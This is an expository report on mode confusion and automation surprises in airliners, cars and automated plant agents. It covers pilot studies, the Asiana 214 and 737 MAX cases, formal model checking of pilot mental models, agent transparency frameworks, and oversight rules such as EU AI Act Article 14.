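Psychologists first described mode errors in simple computer programs such as word processors, where a keystroke that types a letter in one mode may delete a line in another. These programs act only on the user's input, so the mistake is always a user action, and its result usually appears at once.

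Sarter and Woods argue that automation that acts by itself makes it harder for operators to keep track of modes. An operator can then go wrong by doing nothing, for example by letting an airplane continue in a mode that should have been switched off. A wrong setting may also have no visible effect for a long time. When two people share the system, one can change the mode without the other noticing. Sarter and Woods trace the loss of mode awareness to gaps in the operator's mental model as well as to weak feedback.

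Automation surprises can occur without a mode error. For example, 737-300 pilots described reducing the cruise speed on one page of the flight management system and expecting the new value to carry over to the descent. It didn't, so the airplane sped up when the descent began. The airplane was in the mode the pilots expected, but its target speed was not what they thought.

To test mode awareness, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated trip containing situations likely to expose gaps in their knowledge. In one, the pilots had to abandon a takeoff. If this happens below 64 knots on the 737, the autothrottle keeps supplying takeoff thrust, and the pilot must disconnect it. Thirteen of the 20 didn't realize that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust. Some of them could describe the active modes correctly afterward, so they had the knowledge but hadn't used it during the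 abandoned takeoff. Only four pilots handled the automation completely correctly, and one of them was following the standard procedure without understanding why it worked.

The pilots also struggled to get out of modes. When air traffic control told them to break off an approach to avoid a collision, most knew only one of the several ways to disengage the approach mode, and 14 believed at least one wrong method would work. They were weakest at looking ahead, and only five knew when the mode for abandoning a landing would become available.

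Aviation Today describes a later Ohio State study that applied the idea to the A320. The lever that controls the A320's thrust also selects autothrottle modes. If a pilot abandons a landing above 100 feet, the autothrottle stays on and manages the thrust. Below 100 feet, it disconnects, and the same lever position commands full power. Of 18 pilots who abandoned a landing below that height, only one stayed within the safe speed for the flaps, by turning off all the automation. Five reached the airplane's maximum operating speed near the ground.

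In both experiments, the researchers chose situations they knew to be awkward. The failure rates are therefore good evidence that pilots' knowledge has gaps, but they don't measure how often those gaps cause trouble on ordinary flights.

### How often pilots are surprised

Sarter and Woods asked pilots of the 737-300 whether the automation still surprised them, and 67% said it did, compared with about 55% in Wiener's earlier survey. They sent the survey to 887 pilots at one airline and 135 (about 15%) replied, so pilots whom the automation had surprised may be overrepresented.

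Previous experience with computerized cockpits seems to matter. Of the 104 pilots who came to the 737-300 without it, 72% agreed that the plane still surprised them, compared with 42% of the 19 who had it. The gap was wider when pilots were asked whether there were modes and features they didn't understand (54% against 11%), though 19 people is a small group. In the pilots' own descriptions of surprises, the most common complaint about flight behavior was that they couldn't work out how the automation calculated its descent path.

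Incident reports give a different view, because pilots file them only when something has gone wrong. Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, summarize an analysis by Vakil and colleagues of reports that pilots sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System from 1990 to 1994. The analysts found 184 automation surprises and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of the 184 reports |
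|---|---|
| Mistakes in entering the flight plan | 46% |
| A failure, such as faulty hardware or a database error | 34% |
| Failure to detect or anticipate a mode change | 20% |
| Insufficient knowledge of the avionics | 18% |
| Poor coordination between crew members | 14% |

The shares add up to 132% because about 30% of the reports fell into more than one category. Missed mode changes account for only a fifth of the reports, so a perfect mode display would not have helped in most of these incidents. A display that showed where the entered plan would take the airplane might have helped in more of them. The analysts also used a broader definition of automation surprise than this report does. A third of their cases involved something broken, whereas this report uses the term only when the automation works as designed. Because reporting is voluntary, the numbers can't show how often such incidents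 occur.

In 1994, a China Airlines A300 crashed at Nagoya, killing 264 people, after its crew and autopilot worked against each other. The crash prompted a wider inquiry by a team from the Federal Aviation Administration, European regulators and universities, which examined airliners from four manufacturers. The team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), describes a "universal message of concern" about mode awareness on every aircraft type.

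The FAA later had a joint group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers review the subject again (PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, 2013). By then some new cockpits had improved and some airlines had begun requiring pilots to call out every mode change, but mode selection errors still appeared in 27% of the accidents the group reviewed. When observers on ordinary flights rated a crew's use of automation as poor or marginal, the crew's use of modes had contributed in more than 40% of cases, in both climb and descent.

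Calling out modes did not fully protect crews from mode confusion. According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, the crews who avoided confusion anticipated what a mode would do and briefed each other beyond what the procedures required. Several airlines told the group that they had emphasized mode awareness too much, and that pilots were reciting mode labels without relating them to the airplane's path. For the long term, the group recommended designing airplanes with fewer and simpler modes and better feedback when modes change.

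A follow-up by ACT ARC (2016), a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, reports that research on whether callouts work is mixed. It notes that busy pilots often miss callouts and sometimes deliberately skip them. Modes also change most often during busy periods, so pilots are more likely to omit callouts when there are more mode changes to track.

### Comparing the pilot's model with the machine

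Surveys and simulator studies identify a cause of mode confusion after it has confused someone. Designers can also look for these causes on paper, by writing down how the automation changes modes and how a pilot thinks it does, then searching for a sequence of events after which the two descriptions give different modes.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) examines an incident from a NASA simulator study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One MD-88 crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the capture, and began to climb. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot started its capture maneuver, and a tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the vertical speed. The airplane climbed through 5,000 feet, and the captain said, "Five thousand.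 Oops, it didn't arm." The airplane leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

The capture had armed, but the adjustment canceled it. In the simplified diagram below, "arm" means the pilot arms the capture, "near" means the airplane gets close to the selected altitude, "arrive" means it reaches that altitude, and "adjust" means the pilot changes the vertical speed. If a state has no arrow for an event, that event leaves the state unchanged.

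**The machine**

```
OPEN CLIMB --arm--> ARMED CLIMB --near--> CAPTURING --arrive--> LEVEL
    ^                                         |
    +----------------- adjust ----------------+
```

A pilot might have a simpler model and assume that once the capture is armed, the airplane will stop at the selected altitude, and that changing the vertical speed only changes how quickly it gets there.

**The pilot's model**

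```
OPEN CLIMB --arm--> LIMITED CLIMB --arrive--> LEVEL
```

The pilot's model has no separate state for capturing. This may not matter, because a good mental model leaves out details that make no difference to the operator. To find out whether this one does, we run both diagrams side by side and, after each event, compare whether each predicts that the airplane will stop climbing at the selected altitude.

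| Event | Machine | Will it stop? | Pilot's model | Will it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Open climb | No | Open climb | No |
| Arm | Armed climb | Yes | Limited climb | Yes |
| Near | Capturing | Yes | Limited climb | Yes |
| Adjust | Open climb | **No** | Limited climb | **Yes** |

The last row shows the captain's situation. Four machine states and three states in the pilot's model make 12 possible pairs, few enough to check by hand. Real systems have far too many pairs for that, so Rushby used a program called Murφ, which tries every possible order of events and prints the sequence that leads to a disagreement between the machine and the pilot's model. Murφ found this sequence in 0.24 seconds.

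The obvious repair seems to be leaving the capture armed until the airplane is level, as two researchers who had analyzed the same design by hand proposed. When Rushby added this repair to his model, the program took minutes to find a new disagreement. Pressing the altitude hold button now disarmed the capture, although the pilot's model still had it armed. He fixed that, and the program found a third disagreement, again in minutes. A second press of the capture button during the level-off disarmed the capture while the airplane continued to level off. After he made the button do nothing during the level-off, the program searched every reachable state and found no disagreement.

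Rushby also used the method to test a display. He added an event in which the pilot misremembers whether the capture is armed, and the program found numerous errors. He then added a light that is on whenever the capture is armed and had the modeled pilot check it before every action. With these changes, the two models agreed after every pilot action. The result depends on the pilot looking at the light every time, which the eye-tracking studies of mode labels give little reason to expect.

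The MD-88 captain could not have read a label in the tenth of a second before the adjustment. But at 4,000 feet per minute, the airplane took about 15 more seconds to reach 5,000 feet, and the display correctly showed throughout that no capture was armed. A display that drew attention to the canceled capture could have helped during that time.

In *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, Degani and Heymann analyze a related problem in another autopilot and show why training alone can't remove it. Suppose the airplane is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet and the autopilot begins its capture at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, air traffic control tells the crew to descend. If the pilot sets 8,000 feet, the airplane descends and levels off there. If the pilot sets 6,000, the autopilot ignores the setting and the airplane keeps climbing with no limit. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below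 7,000 feet, where the capture began.

Pilots' manuals did not mention this condition, so the pilots' model was inadequate. Teaching pilots the condition wouldn't have solved the problem, because the height at which the capture begins varies from climb to climb and the display doesn't record it. A pilot would have to notice the mode change and read the altimeter at that instant. In one reported incident, a crew climbing to 27,000 feet was told to descend to 24,000 and set the new altitude after the capture had begun. The airplane kept climbing, slowly enough that neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude, when they were at 28,500 feet.

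If the same action can have two different results, any agent display must show the operator what decides between them. In this example, it could show the height at which the capture began or, better, whether the airplane will stop at the altitude just selected.

A search proves whether the described machine can get into a state that the described pilot wouldn't expect, but only for the kinds of disagreement the analyst checked. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* describes such methods as proving properties of an "appropriately scaled model" of a system. The proof doesn't show that the descriptions match a real autopilot and a real pilot. Rushby says he doesn't know if his specification is accurate for the MD-88, and he chose a pilot's model that seemed plausible without testing whether pilots hold it.

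A designer can act on a disagreement without settling that question, since a design that could mislead a plausible pilot is worth fixing even if it would mislead only some pilots. A check that finds no disagreement is harder to rely on, because real pilots may hold a model that nobody thought to check. The method also leaves out pilots who know the rule but are distracted or don't recall it in time, like those in the abandoned takeoff. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, therefore paired the exhaustive search with a simulation of events over time.

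### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, although the airplane was working as designed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) that three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people on board were seriously injured.

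The slides in the NTSB's *Operational Factors* describe the mode changes during the crew's visual approach. Without calling out the change, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that flies the airplane to the altitude set on the panel. That altitude was above the airplane, so the automation began to climb. To stop the climb, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, and the autothrottle went into HOLD, a mode in which it no longer manages airspeed.

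Pilots knew this sequence as the "FLCH trap", after the label on the flight level change button, according to AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014). As in the canceled capture, the pilot took an ordinary action, pulling back the levers to stop an unwanted climb, and presumably had a mental model that did not link that action to the loss of speed control. Asiana argued, according to KQED, that its pilots reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the airplane flying fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the crash.

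The NTSB mainly blamed the crew. Its probable cause includes their mismanaged descent, unintended shutdown of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and delay in abandoning the landing. It listed the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, as a contributing factor. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that the board thought the inadequate description made a mode error more likely.

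Both accounts fit the facts. The crew could have caught the error by watching the airspeed, which was in front of them throughout, but they had less reason to watch it if they believed the autothrottle was controlling it. The mode label correctly read HOLD, but a warning that nothing was controlling the speed would have been much plainer.

### Drivers who mistake the mode

Many cars now combine cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with a system that steers to stay in the lane. The two can switch off separately. If the lane markings fade, for example, the steering may stop while the cruise control stays on. On a straight road the car feels much the same as before, so the driver may not notice until the next bend.

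In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, tested whether people could tell from a dashboard display which driving systems were active. Volunteers watched video of the display in a Mercedes with adaptive cruise control and automated steering, and half of them first took a short lesson on what the symbols meant. Many didn't recognize when the steering was inactive, including some who had taken the lesson. Watching a video is easier than driving because there is nothing else to attend to, but the volunteers also couldn't feel the steering wheel.

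In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over its Autosteer feature. One risk listed in the recall notice is that a driver may not recognize that Autosteer has been canceled or was never on. Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis but sent out a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to turn on and off. The following April, the regulator opened an investigation into whether the update had gone far enough.

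## What the display tells the operator

Many cars that can steer themselves within a lane also have electronic stability control, which stops skids. Drivers need to know whether the steering is active, because they must take over when it isn't. They can ignore stability control, which works in the background. A designer therefore has to decide whether to show an automatic function before deciding what to say about it.

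### When to leave a function out

Boeing chose to leave out MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down function. The MAX's larger engines didn't fit under the wings of the old airframe, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made pilots more likely to raise the nose too far on takeoff and risk a stall. MCAS compensated for this so that the airplane would fly like the earlier 737s that pilots already knew.

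Leaving MCAS out also saved Boeing trouble with the regulator. According to Skraaning and colleagues, Boeing's meeting minutes recorded a warning that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and the company classed it as part of the existing speed trim system. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training material.

In the two crashes, the pilots knew that the nose was dropping. They had no way to infer that one function was pushing it down, that the function was responding to a false reading, or that it would push again after they corrected it. A manual entry would have taught them how MCAS worked, but it wouldn't have shown them in flight that MCAS was acting. The failure light that Boeing considered might not have helped much, because on both flights MCAS responded as designed to the reading it received.

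Stability control and MCAS are both component-level automation that acts without the operator's approval. A driver rarely has to counteract stability control when it acts wrongly, whereas the pilots had to undo what MCAS did by trimming the stabilizer by hand. This suggests that a designer can reasonably hide a function if the operator will never have to counteract it, even when it is working from bad data. Skraaning and colleagues leave open whether any general rule can identify such functions. Their case for hiding stability control rests on its safety record, and they cite no experiment comparing hidden and visible versions.

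*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) uses the same crashes to argue that people must be able to take full control because they are responsible for the result. MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots persistently tried to override it. A display could have told the pilots that MCAS was doing this, but they also needed to know how to stop it.

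### What there is to show

An agent that runs a plant start-up belongs on a display, since the operator has to take over if it stops before finishing. The simplest thing to show is its current action, but even this has to be defined carefully. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent programming language in which a task disappeared from the agent's list when the agent could take it no further, so anyone watching the list couldn't tell whether the agent had finished the task or failed at it.

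Archibald and colleagues gave every task a status (pending, active, success or failure) and a progress estimate, which is the agent's position on its current path divided by the length of that path. An agent at the third of four points on its path is 75% done. If its action then fails and it switches to the second point of a five-point alternative, the estimate drops to 40%, which shows the operator that the agent has changed its plan. The estimate counts steps, not minutes, so a start-up agent at step 41 of 100 is 41% done even if one of the remaining steps takes three hours.

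The display should also show the agent's goal, because an agent can carry out every step correctly while pursuing a goal the operator doesn't want. The 737-300s that sped up at the start of a descent were in the mode their pilots expected but had the wrong target speed, which no mode label could have shown.

Jalaeian and colleagues want a display to show the current mode, how the automation works in it, what it is trying to achieve, and what will make it change to another mode. The display would keep the mode permanently visible and give clear notice of every change. The label VNAV ALT meets only the requirement to show the current mode. A label that met the others might read "Holding 33,000 feet. Will not start descent without a new command." Nine pilots in the 747 test looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing, and such a label would have given them a reason to act. It would take up far more room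 than a strip of short labels allows, though. A display could never list all 289 of the MD-11's rules for changing vertical modes, so the most useful rule to show is probably the one that will apply next.

Jalaeian and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe how the automation generally turns its data into decisions, from local explanations, which explain its current decision. A global explanation such as "The agent reads temperature sensor A only" improves the operator's mental model, while a local one such as "Heating paused because sensor A reads 262 °C" updates the operator's understanding of the current situation. The operator needs both to catch a drifting sensor.

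Reasons also let the operator correct the agent. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a paper on military agents, gives the example of an agent that plans a route around three constraints when the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer applies. Without an explanation, the operator may never realize that the plan is worse than it needs to be. Even a short reason can mislead, however. In one experiment the paper reviews, an agent gave reasons such as "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour", meaning that it had received the information an hour earlier. A hurried operator could easily think the fog would last an hour.

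The agent's limits are harder to show, because the agent may not detect them. Jalaeian and colleagues point out that automation can't reliably determine when its picture of the world is wrong. For example, a self-driving car with mud-covered sensors may treat a clear road as full of obstacles. They recommend placing the automation's output beside related information, including data the automation doesn't use, so that a person can spot a mismatch, as an operator could with the steam line's two temperature sensors.

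An operator planning the next half hour needs to know the agent's next action and its projected result. For example, an operator could agree with the agent's plan to open the main valve at 15:30 but doubt the projection that the turbine inlet will be at full pressure by 15:50.

Any of these items can be uncertain, including sensor readings and forecasts. "Hold ends in about 10 minutes, 25 if the drain valve sticks" gives the operator more information than "Hold ends in 10 minutes". But the stated uncertainty covers only the kinds of error that the designers thought of. If a sensor has drifted and nothing in the agent checks for drift, the agent will report high confidence in a wrong temperature.

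The designer must also choose how forcefully to present each item. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by assertiveness, from showing information neutrally to highlighting it, making recommendations, interrupting the operator's work, and taking over. They warn that a forceful message can do substantial harm if it is misleading, so designers should use no more force than the situation needs. Some situations do need a forceful message. For example, Archibald and colleagues describe a drone that lands itself after an engine fault and then sends its location to a human teammate, who might otherwise wait for it to return.

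Software that filters information counts as at least moderately assertive on this scale, because filtering involves a judgment about what matters. Agent displays have to leave out most of the conditions an agent evaluates, so the operator relies on the designer's choice of what to show. One way to reduce this reliance is to let the operator open the rest with a click.

### Three levels of content

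The best-known scheme for organizing this content is the SAT model from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the model, which is based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considers. Level 3 covers its predictions, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and any uncertainty about the prediction.

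Chen and colleagues wanted operators to use an agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They did not expect more transparency to produce more trust, since an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They expected more information to mean more work for the operator, though an agent that calculates the chance of success would offset some of that work by doing the calculation for them.

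The table below shows what each level might add to the start-up display during the planned hold at step 41. The temperatures and times are invented.

| SAT level | What the display reads | What it adds for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1: actions and goals | "Step 41 of 100: planned hold at 250 °C. Goal: warm steam line to 400 °C." | The agent has stopped heating on purpose and has more heating to do. |
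| 2: reasons | "Valve metal is 35 °C cooler than pipe. Limit is 20 °C. Pipe temperature from sensor A." | The operator can check the reason against other instruments. |
| 3: projected outcomes | "Hold ends in about 10 minutes (8 to 15). Heating then resumes. Main valve opens about 15:30." | The operator knows when to look again and what should have happened by then. |

Endsley's levels build on one another, because a person can't understand what they haven't perceived. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate aspects of transparency, and suggest that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome (level 3).

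An operator who saw only levels 1 and 3 could miss a drifting sensor. Suppose sensor A reads 262 °C when the pipe is at 240 °C, and the agent pauses heating because the limit for this step is 250 °C. Level 1 would read "Heating paused" and level 3 "Heating resumes in about 10 minutes", and both would look normal. Only level 2 would identify sensor A and show its reading, which the operator could compare with sensor B's. Levels 1 and 3 are enough when the agent's data is sound, but they don't show whether it is.

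The 2018 paper extends the model to agents that take information from people as well as give it, a version called Dynamic SAT. Both sides share their goals, reasoning and predictions, and a change in one of these affects the others. If a start-up operator tells the agent that a maintenance crew needs the drain valve closed until 15:00, the agent's plan changes, along with its reasons and its forecast for the main valve. The operator can see from the display that the agent has taken the message into account. An early example in the paper is a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad and displays what it infers the soldiers are doing. A soldier can see when the robot has misread the squad, but soldiers could not correct the robot in the version tested.

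### Where the levels blur

Skraaning and colleagues criticize how designers have applied the SAT model. In their review, displays built on it differed in what they placed at each level, even when they came from the laboratory that invented the model, and some put the same content at more than one level. They also describe an earlier report of theirs that found the model's conceptual foundations weak and its content and structure ambiguous.

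The ambiguity appears in the Army's own publications. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) lists the agent's purpose under both level 1 and level 2, and puts its performance at level 1 but its history of performance at level 3. In an experiment with the supply robot, the level 1 display included the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning, which sounds like a reason, and the level 2 display added the main "motivator" behind its actions. The original model puts uncertainty in level 3, but in this experiment it was a separate addition.

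*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) also divides the content into three levels based on Endsley's, but it puts the agent's goals at level 2 and its planned actions at level 3, while the SAT model puts both at level 1.

This matters most for experiments. If two research teams each report that adding level 2 helped operators, but one added goals and the other added reasons, their results don't support each other. Skraaning and colleagues therefore consider it too early to accept the model even as a design framework, regardless of the mixed experimental results.

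The 2018 paper and the 2019 report both predate this criticism, but the 2018 paper suggests a partial defense. It describes the levels as independent, each naming a kind of information that the agent should convey. On that reading, the model works as a checklist, and it matters little whether a designer lists the goal under level 1 or level 2 as long as the goal is on the screen.

The defense doesn't cover the experiments that tested the model. The supply robot experiment and the experiments with an agent that planned missions for unmanned vehicles added the levels in order, usually starting with level 1 alone, then level 2 and finally level 3. None of them tried levels 1 and 3 without level 2, the combination that Chen and colleagues had suggested for urgent situations. Adding levels in order treats them as increasing doses of information, which makes sense only if researchers know what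 each level contains.

Some of the blurring may be unavoidable. "Waiting for drain valve" is a good line for the start-up display because its four words give the agent's current state, why it stopped and what will let it continue. Separating these into three levels would make the display longer but no clearer. Experimenters could avoid much of the confusion by reporting exactly what each display showed, not only its level.

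### Other ways to divide the content

A year before the SAT model, Joseph Lyons proposed a set of models for communication between robots and people, which Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, sets out in detail. Four of them concern what a robot should convey about itself and its surroundings:

- The intentional model covers why the robot exists and how it goes about its purpose, including whether it could ever override a person.
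- The task model covers what it is doing now, its goals, its progress, its capabilities and its tendency to make errors.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions.
- The environmental model covers how it senses its surroundings and what it has found there.

Two more models concern people. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which tasks and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers the robot's estimate of the operator's condition, such as stress or fatigue.

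The intentional model fills a gap in SAT, which mostly describes the agent at a given moment. The 737 MAX pilots needed to know before takeoff that the plane had a function that could counter their control inputs, and the intentional model includes that fact. Training and manuals may be the best place for such information, with the display as a reminder.

The human state model is more contentious. Lyons proposed that a robot could recommend a higher level of autonomy when it detects that the operator is exhausted, or take control if the operator's condition made the situation unsafe. Jalaeian and colleagues hold that people must always be able to take full control and that automation must follow their directions. The two positions conflict when the robot misreads the operator. If a start-up agent mistakes a quiet operator for a sleeping one and locks the controls, the operator needs a way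 to get them back at once.

Li and colleagues consider when an agent should communicate and through which sense, as well as what it should communicate. On timing, they distinguish immediate actions, short-term plans and long-term goals. At a given moment, the start-up agent could correctly be described as opening a drain valve, warming the steam line or bringing the plant back into service. They advise designers not to mix these time scales in a single message. They also suggest giving more reasons and predictions during planning or unfamiliar tasks, and short reports of current status while the agent is carrying out a plan, when too much detail could overwhelm an operator under time pressure.

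Other researchers start from what the operator must be able to do. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, name three properties a supervised agent should have. It should be observable, so that the operator can see what it is doing, predictable in its behavior, and directable, so that the operator can change what it does. The SAT levels mostly help the operator observe and predict the agent's behavior. Directability depends on controls, but the display still has to show which parts of the plan the operator can change and whether a change has taken effect.

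Chen and colleagues counted directability as part of transparency, but Saghafian and colleagues describe oversight as a step beyond transparency. Even with a perfect display, an operator needs the authority to intervene and enough time to do so. Saghafian and colleagues cite studies of automated driving in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a side task before they could take over, so an accurate warning ten seconds ahead may still come too late.

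### What the rules demand

In the American certification rules for airliners, section 25.1329 of the federal aviation regulations requires a flight guidance system to indicate its current mode, including armed modes and automatic mode changes. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. Section 25.1302 requires equipment behavior that matters to the crew to be predictable and unambiguous, and to let the crew intervene. Neither section requires the cockpit to show why the automation took an action.

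Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review control room designs using *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), which covers displays for automatic systems. The guidelines are review criteria, not law, so a plant can propose another way to satisfy the regulator.

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest requirement, because it applies across industries. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces in its current form, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and it names "appropriate human-machine interface tools" as one of the means. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to do the following:

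- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behavior;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

The list covers limits and control more fully than reasons and predictions. A provider could argue that a display can satisfy it without forecasting the agent's next action, although it is hard to see how an operator could recognize unexpected behavior without knowing what to expect. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the clause on over-reliance, arguing that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of it. An operator who supervises five agents at once may rely on them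 too much even if the manual clearly warns against it.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The article will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI that counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. For aircraft, the same regulation requires future EU aviation rules on AI safety components to take the Act's requirements into account.

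A start-up agent might or might not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists safety components in critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. But the 2026 regulation limits safety components to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes those meant solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or efficiency. A company that sells its agent as a cheaper way to run start-ups might therefore argue that Article 14 doesn't cover it, even though the operator would need the display just as much.

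Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes.

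## Displays of flight automation

Airliners satisfy the American rule on indicating the current mode with the flight mode annunciator, the strip of short labels near the main flight instruments. On an MD-11 in a descent, the strip might read:

```
355 PITCH  |  NAV1  |  IDLE 14000
```

The target speed is 355 knots, and PITCH means the automation holds that speed by raising or lowering the nose. NAV1 means it is steering along the programmed route. IDLE means the engines are at minimum thrust. The airplane will level off at 14,000 feet. None of these labels shows the purpose of the descent.

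### Two descents with the same labels

PITCH and IDLE name methods of control, and working out the flight path from them takes some physics. With its engines at idle, an airplane must lose altitude to maintain its speed against drag. At a steady speed, the slope of the descent is roughly the drag divided by the weight. If the drag is one-eighteenth of the weight, the airplane drops a foot for every 18 feet it travels, or 1,000 feet in about three nautical miles, which is the rule of thumb the crew used approaching San Francisco. With idle engines, the automation can hold a chosen speed or follow a chosen path, but generally not both. At a higher speed, the drag rises and the airplane descends more steeply.

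Feary and colleagues, who designed a replacement for the MD-11's labels, point out that PITCH and IDLE together stand for more than three different behaviors. Two of these differ on the strip only in the target speed:

| | Late descent | Descent overspeed |
|---|---|---|
| How it arises | A controller keeps the airplane high until it has flown past the point where it should have started down. | The computed path turns out to be too steep to follow without gaining speed. |
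| What the automation is trying to do | Get back down to the path as fast as possible | Hold the speed and wait for the path to flatten out |
| MD-11 strip | 355 PITCH, NAV1, IDLE 14000 | 340 PITCH, NAV1, IDLE 14000 |
| Guidance-FMA | 355, NAV1, LATE DESCENT 14000 | 340, NAV1, DESCENT OVERSPEED 14000 |

The difference matters to the pilot because an airplane in a late descent is more likely to miss an altitude limit at the next point on its route. To learn this from the standard strip, the pilot has to notice that the target speed of 355 knots is about ten knots below the airplane's maximum, remember that the automation picks that target when it is returning the airplane to its descent path, and conclude that the airplane may miss the limit.

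Feary and colleagues trace the problem to earlier airplanes. In a DC-10 or a Boeing 727, the pilot decided what the airplane should do on each leg and the autopilot carried it out. Labels that named the method were enough, since the pilot already knew the aim. In the MD-11, the flight management system also chooses the aims, but the designers kept labels that name the method.

### Naming the behavior

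The Guidance-FMA (FMA is the usual abbreviation for flight mode annunciator) replaces the two control labels with a single name for what the airplane is doing. Normal operation uses eight names, including "climb", "cruise", "early descent" and "late descent". The names also make it a little easier to predict what the airplane will do next, because flights usually go through them in a familiar order.

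Feary and colleagues tested the Guidance-FMA with 27 MD-11 pilots, 25 from Federal Express and two from Swissair, whom they randomly assigned to three groups of nine. One group flew with the ordinary strip and no preparation. Another worked through a tutorial on the vertical automation the night before, which took most of them an hour and a half to two hours. The third group took the same tutorial, with the new labels in its pictures, and flew with the Guidance-FMA.

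Each pilot flew from Portland to Seattle in a simulator with no motion and no outside view, and kept the automation fully engaged for as long as possible. The researchers stopped the flight eight times. At each stop the pilot predicted the next annunciation by sliding printed words and numbers into the windows of a template. The pilot also filled in a quiz on what the airplane was doing, what it would do after the next event, and where its speed and altitude targets came from, such as a controller's clearance or a limit in the flight plan. The method was a freeze probe, but the main flight display stayed on during the stops instead of being blanked as usual.

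| Share of answers correct | Display and training | Training only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next annunciation | 91% | 86% | 79% |
| Current behavior, as published | 83% | 70% | 60% |
| Source of the next altitude target | 96% | 79% | 64% |

The published figures for current behavior are too low. The researchers asked about current behavior at only seven of the eight stops, but the percentages match the scores in their appendix only when those scores are divided by eight. Dividing by seven gives 95%, 79% and 68%, which keeps the groups in the same order and slightly increases the display group's lead.

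### What the display itself contributed

All nine pilots who used the new display had also taken the tutorial, so the display's own contribution is the gap between the first two columns. For the next annunciation, that gap is only about 1.3 answers out of 32, and in the appendix, pilots with both the display and the tutorial differed significantly only from those with neither. Feary and colleagues conclude that pilots need both the display and the training, but the test can't establish that because it had no display-only group, which might have done just as well.

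The display group also had an easier template. Its pilots chose one label, while the others chose one for how the automation controlled speed and another for how it controlled altitude. The researchers counted the single label twice so that every group had the same maximum score. The trained groups' accuracy per label looks similar. Pilots with the new display picked the right behavior 83% of the time, and pilots with training alone picked the right speed label 76% of the time and the right altitude label 82% of the time. About half of the display group's lead came from the altitude number, which the two strips show in the same way.

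The quiz also favored the display group, because its answer sheet used the same behavior names as the Guidance-FMA and the screen was still on, so a pilot could copy the answer. At the stop that the researchers call "Late Descent", eight of the nine pilots with the new display named the current behavior correctly, compared with four of those with training alone and five of those with neither. Letting pilots read off the answer is the purpose of a display, but it means that the 95% measures reading at least as much as understanding. The question about the source of the altitude target is a better test of understanding, because the tested strip didn't name the source. The display group scored 96% on that question, significantly better than the 64% for pilots with neither aid.

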